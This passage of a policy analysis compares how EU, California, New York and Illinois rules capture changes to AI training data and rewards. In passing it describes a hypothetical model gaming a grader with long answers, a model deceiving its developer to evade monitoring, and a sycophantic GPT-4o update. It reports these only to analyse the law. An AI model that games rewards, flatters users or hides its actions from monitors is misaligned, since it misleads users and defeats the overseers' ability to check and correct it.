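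The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a form for this documentation. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. On the form, providers describe the main stages of training, the key design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for, in a recommended 400 words, and explain how and why they made those choices in a recommended 200 more. Other fields cover how the data was selected and its total amount. The form has no field for each source's share of the data or for the date of a change.

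Developers can answer the form in very general terms. In the form's example, a model learns to predict the next word in one pass over a large collection of text, then trains on human preferences for ten passes. This description could apply to a run that used one data mixture or five.

Signatories must update the documentation when relevant information changes, and keep old versions until ten years after the model goes on the market. This requirement is the closest EU equivalent to a change log. But signatories only have to complete the documentation by the time the model goes on the market, and they don't have to produce an earlier version, so the first version can describe the training recipe as it stood at the end of training.

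A provider who starts writing the documentation shortly before release probably complies, because the duty applies only to models placed on the market and the code sets its deadline at that point. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) leave some room for a stricter reading. Under them, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and providers are expected to keep the documentation up to date throughout the lifecycle. A regulator could argue that this means keeping records from the first day of training. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

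The form has a field for a hash of the released model, which would let a regulator check that the documentation belongs to the right weights. It has no hash field for datasets or earlier checkpoints. Signatories promise to protect the documentation from "unintended alterations", and a hash chain could also expose deliberate ones.

Companies that build products on a model get information about its architecture, where its data came from and how the provider cleaned that data. They do not get the descriptions of the training process or the reasons for design choices. The AI Office can request those from the provider, and national authorities can request them through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and can cover only what is strictly necessary.

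Providers of free and open-source models don't have to write this documentation at all unless the model carries systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than $10^{25}$ operations. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model took about

$$6\times(32\times10^{9})\times(6.4\times10^{12})\approx1.2\times10^{24}$$

operations, roughly an eighth of that. A project like Marin could therefore be exempt from writing a confidential file about its training, although it already publishes far more than the file would contain.

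### When does extra computation create a duty?

Computing power is the only part of a training plan that a provider may have to report to the EU before or during the run. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold for systemic risk. In its guidelines, the Commission advises providers to estimate the total computing power before pretraining starts and to monitor it afterwards.

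Suppose a developer plans a run of $9\times10^{24}$ operations and later extends it by 20%. The new total is $1.08\times10^{25}$, so the developer has to notify the Commission. If it had instead replaced the entire data mixture and kept the run the same length, it would not have had to.

The reported total for computation would not help much in finding abandoned branches of a run. Estimates are allowed to be off by up to 30%, and developers can leave out computation that helped only by teaching people something, such as exploratory research. Marin processed about 7.5 trillion tokens to produce a model trained on 6.4 trillion, and that difference would fit within the permitted error.

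A separate test applies when one company modifies another's model. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission considers the modifier a new provider if

$$\frac{C_{\text{modification}}}{C_{\text{original}}}>\frac{1}{3},$$

where $C$ is the computing power used in training. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other. A new provider has to document only its own modification. The Commission expects few companies to reach the threshold for now.

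This test is a poor guide to how much a change of data affects a model. Suppose a company releases a model after 80% of its planned pretraining, and another company does the remaining 20% on different data. The ratio is $0.2/0.8=0.25$, which is below the threshold of a third. The ratio for Marin's Mantis cooldown would be lower, about 0.20, yet the choice between the Mantis and Bison cooldowns changed the GSM8K score by 14 points. The Commission does call its threshold indicative, and the underlying criterion is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

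Under this test, the original provider's changes never count as a new model, however large they are, because everything it does after pretraining starts is part of the same model's lifecycle.

### The public summary of training data

Article 53 also requires every provider, including those of open-source models, to publish a summary of the content used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) prescribes its form. The summary covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, but the provider doesn't have to reveal the exact mix of sources. The provider reports the amount of text as one of three ranges (less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion), so two runs could use amounts of text that differ by a factor of 9,000 and still report the same range.

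How much detail a provider must give depends on where the data came from. It must name a public dataset that makes up more than 3% of all the public data used for that medium, such as text or images, and can describe smaller ones in general terms. For pages it collected from the web, it must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. For data licensed from rights holders, it only has to say that it has licensing agreements and which media they cover. It must also say whether it trained on users' conversations and whether it used AI-generated data.

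If the provider later trains a released model on more data, it may have to update the summary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, updates are due every six months, or sooner if the new data requires a materially significant change. Each version is dated and links to any earlier versions. Outsiders can therefore compare versions, but only for the categories in the template.

Early compliance was poor. More than six months after the template appeared, major providers had released updated models without publishing summaries. The Commission could not fine them at the time.

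Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. It can also demand information, evaluate models itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

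Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. If information about the training data of such a model no longer exists, or would be disproportionately hard to recover, the provider can say so and explain the gap. The notice has no similar allowance for newer models, so developers have a reason to record their data sources during training. They have less reason to record the order or proportions of the data, which the summary doesn't require.

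### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier models", those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. When a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, it must publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. The report must give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the involvement of outside evaluators. The bill does not require the report to cover training data or rewards.

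Each large developer decides for itself what counts as a substantial modification, and must explain how it decides in the safety framework it is required to publish. One company might look at the amount of additional training and another at changes in test scores, so the same update could require a report from one but not the other.

SB 53 is stricter about changes to a developer's framework than about changes to a model. A large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not have to justify introducing a new reward in training.

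SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This ban is probably the part of the law most relevant to training records, because a developer that says it tested the released model for dangerous abilities needs to know which checkpoint it tested and what changed afterwards.

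Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Most of the listed kinds of incident involve actual harm, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A reward that taught a model to hide its actions from monitors might lead to such an incident, but OpenAI's goblins would not have qualified. The public can't obtain the reports through a records request, but the office will publish anonymized totals every year from 2027.

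SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security from the documents it publishes. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This retention rule for published documents covers only redacted material, so it doesn't apply to training changes the developer never wrote down.

California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer has to publish a report but faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't. The law also protects employees who report dangers or violations, but only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who knows why the team changed a data mixture may not be protected.

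An earlier California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, according to the digest at the start of SB 53. They must do so each time before they make a system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians. The requirement took effect in January 2026. It covers systems released since January 2022 and is not limited to frontier models.

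New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, resembles SB 53. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls the California, New York and Illinois laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from Illinois' audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists duties common to the EU, California and New York, including system or model cards, risk assessments and incident reports, but the list does not include a history of training.

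Illinois' governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Its disclosure and whistleblower rules take effect on January 1, 2027, and its audit and framework requirements take effect a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarizes the text as requiring developers to produce a transparency report before they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, as in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

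The audits are the largest addition. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that an independent third party will audit each large developer's compliance. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) reports that developers must keep the unredacted audit reports for as long as the model is in use plus five years, publish redacted versions, and send copies to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. This retention rule covers the audit reports, so it doesn't by itself require developers to keep the training records the auditor examined.

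A voluntary White House accord of September 2026 could bring in auditors sooner. According to the Associated Press, the companies that signed it agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor might well ask for training records, but a company could legally refuse to provide them, even though doing so would break its commitment.

### Two changes that the law might miss

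Suppose a company with more than $500 million in revenue pretrains a closed model on 15 trillion tokens, using more than $10^{26}$ operations. After 12 trillion tokens, or 80% of the run, it raises the share of code from 20% to 40% and cuts web text, using datasets it already had. Two weeks before release, it finds that the model has learned to get higher scores from a grader by writing long answers. The company switches to a new grader, trains the model for another week and releases it. The table shows where each change would have to appear, assuming every rule is in force.

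| Document | New data mixture | New reward signal |
|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Nowhere | Nowhere, though the new grader's name may appear |
| EU file for the AI Office | In the file, if the developer considers it a key design choice | The aim of the final reward, but not necessarily the switch |
| EU information for companies that build on the model | Nowhere | Nowhere |
| AB 2013 data documentation | Probably nowhere, because the datasets are the same | Probably nowhere |
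| Transparency reports in California, New York and Illinois | Nowhere | Nowhere, but claims about safety tests must not mislead |
| Incident report to California | Nowhere | Only if the fault led to a critical safety incident |
| Illinois audit | Only if it bears on the developer's compliance | Only if it bears on the developer's compliance |

The EU's public summary would look the same with or without the new mixture. Code would rise from 20% to

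$$0.8\times20\%+0.2\times40\%=24\%$$

of the whole run, but the summary contains no percentages, and the total stays in the box for more than 10 trillion tokens.

The result could differ if the company brought in a new public dataset. If all the text came from public datasets and the model read each one once, a dataset that supplied a share $s$ of the last fifth of the run would need a name in the summary only if

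$$0.2\,s>0.03,$$

which means more than 15% of that phase. In Marin's run, where Mantis was about a sixth of the total, the threshold would have been about 18%. All of the mathematics datasets in Mantis together made up about 15%. Under these assumptions, a company could describe data that contributed to a gain like Mantis's as "other publicly available datasets".

Whether the developer must disclose the new reward depends on how the grader works. The template treats AI feedback in reinforcement learning as a form of synthetic data, so the developer would have to name the new grader if it were another company's model and already on the market. But the list of models would not show that this one had replaced another a week before training ended. If the new reward were a short program, it would not appear in the list at all.

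The safety tests carry more legal risk than the reward itself. Suppose the company tested the model for help with biological weapons before it switched graders, and didn't repeat the test. If its transparency report presented the old results as describing the released model, California's attorney general could argue that the statement was misleading. The company might reply that it reasonably expected the new grader to make no difference. It could publish an equally outdated mathematics score without breaching SB 53, because the law's ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and the developer's framework.

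The EU's rules are also stricter about safety than about performance. A provider of a model with systemic risk has to assess that risk continuously, and the Commission's guidelines suggest more thorough assessments before key decisions. Releasing a model whose reward changed a week or two earlier seems like a good example.

If the company instead replaced the grader two weeks after release, the EU documentation would be more useful. The company would have to update it if the relevant information had changed, and keep the old version, so the AI Office could compare the two. In California, the company would have to publish a new transparency report only if the change counted as substantial under its own definition. It could decide that an update like the sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025 was too small to report.

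### How much should stay confidential?

The main legal argument for confidentiality is that it protects trade secrets. The AI Act's preamble calls for a public summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The European Commission argues that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges it to balance both sides' interests. It therefore requires specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights, and lets companies keep confidential exactly how they select data and train models.

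Safety is another reason to keep reports confidential. California's legislature found that publishing incident reports could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. A precise account of how a reward led a model to evade monitoring might help somebody deliberately train another model to do the same. Confidentiality may also make companies more candid, although all of these laws also rely on penalties.

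The Commission lists several groups that benefit from knowing what a model was trained on. Authors can find out whether a company used their work, people can exercise their data protection rights, and researchers can study the risks that come with the data. Customers and competitors can learn whether a company trained on another model's outputs. California's legislature says that voluntary reporting has not been consistent or sufficient across developers.

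These arguments explain a good deal about the EU's template. An author needs to know whether a company used her website, but not when in training it did so. The template therefore serves copyright holders fairly well, but it is almost useless for finding out why one model scores higher than another. The Commission mentions researchers among the beneficiaries, but they would need the proportions and the dates to separate the effect of better data from that of a better training method.

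Developers can justify keeping the exact data mixture or reward code secret much more easily than hiding the fact that they made a change. A company could publish the sentence "we replaced a reward signal after the main safety tests and repeated four of the nine tests" without helping a rival much, and readers would know which results to discount. SB 53 already requires developers who redact information to tell readers what kind they removed and why. Legislators could apply the same rule to training changes and have developers keep the details in a file for regulators.

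The AI Office has to justify each request for a developer's confidential files, which is hard to do for a change that nobody outside the company has heard of. A brief, dated public notice of the change would give the office a reason to ask for the files.
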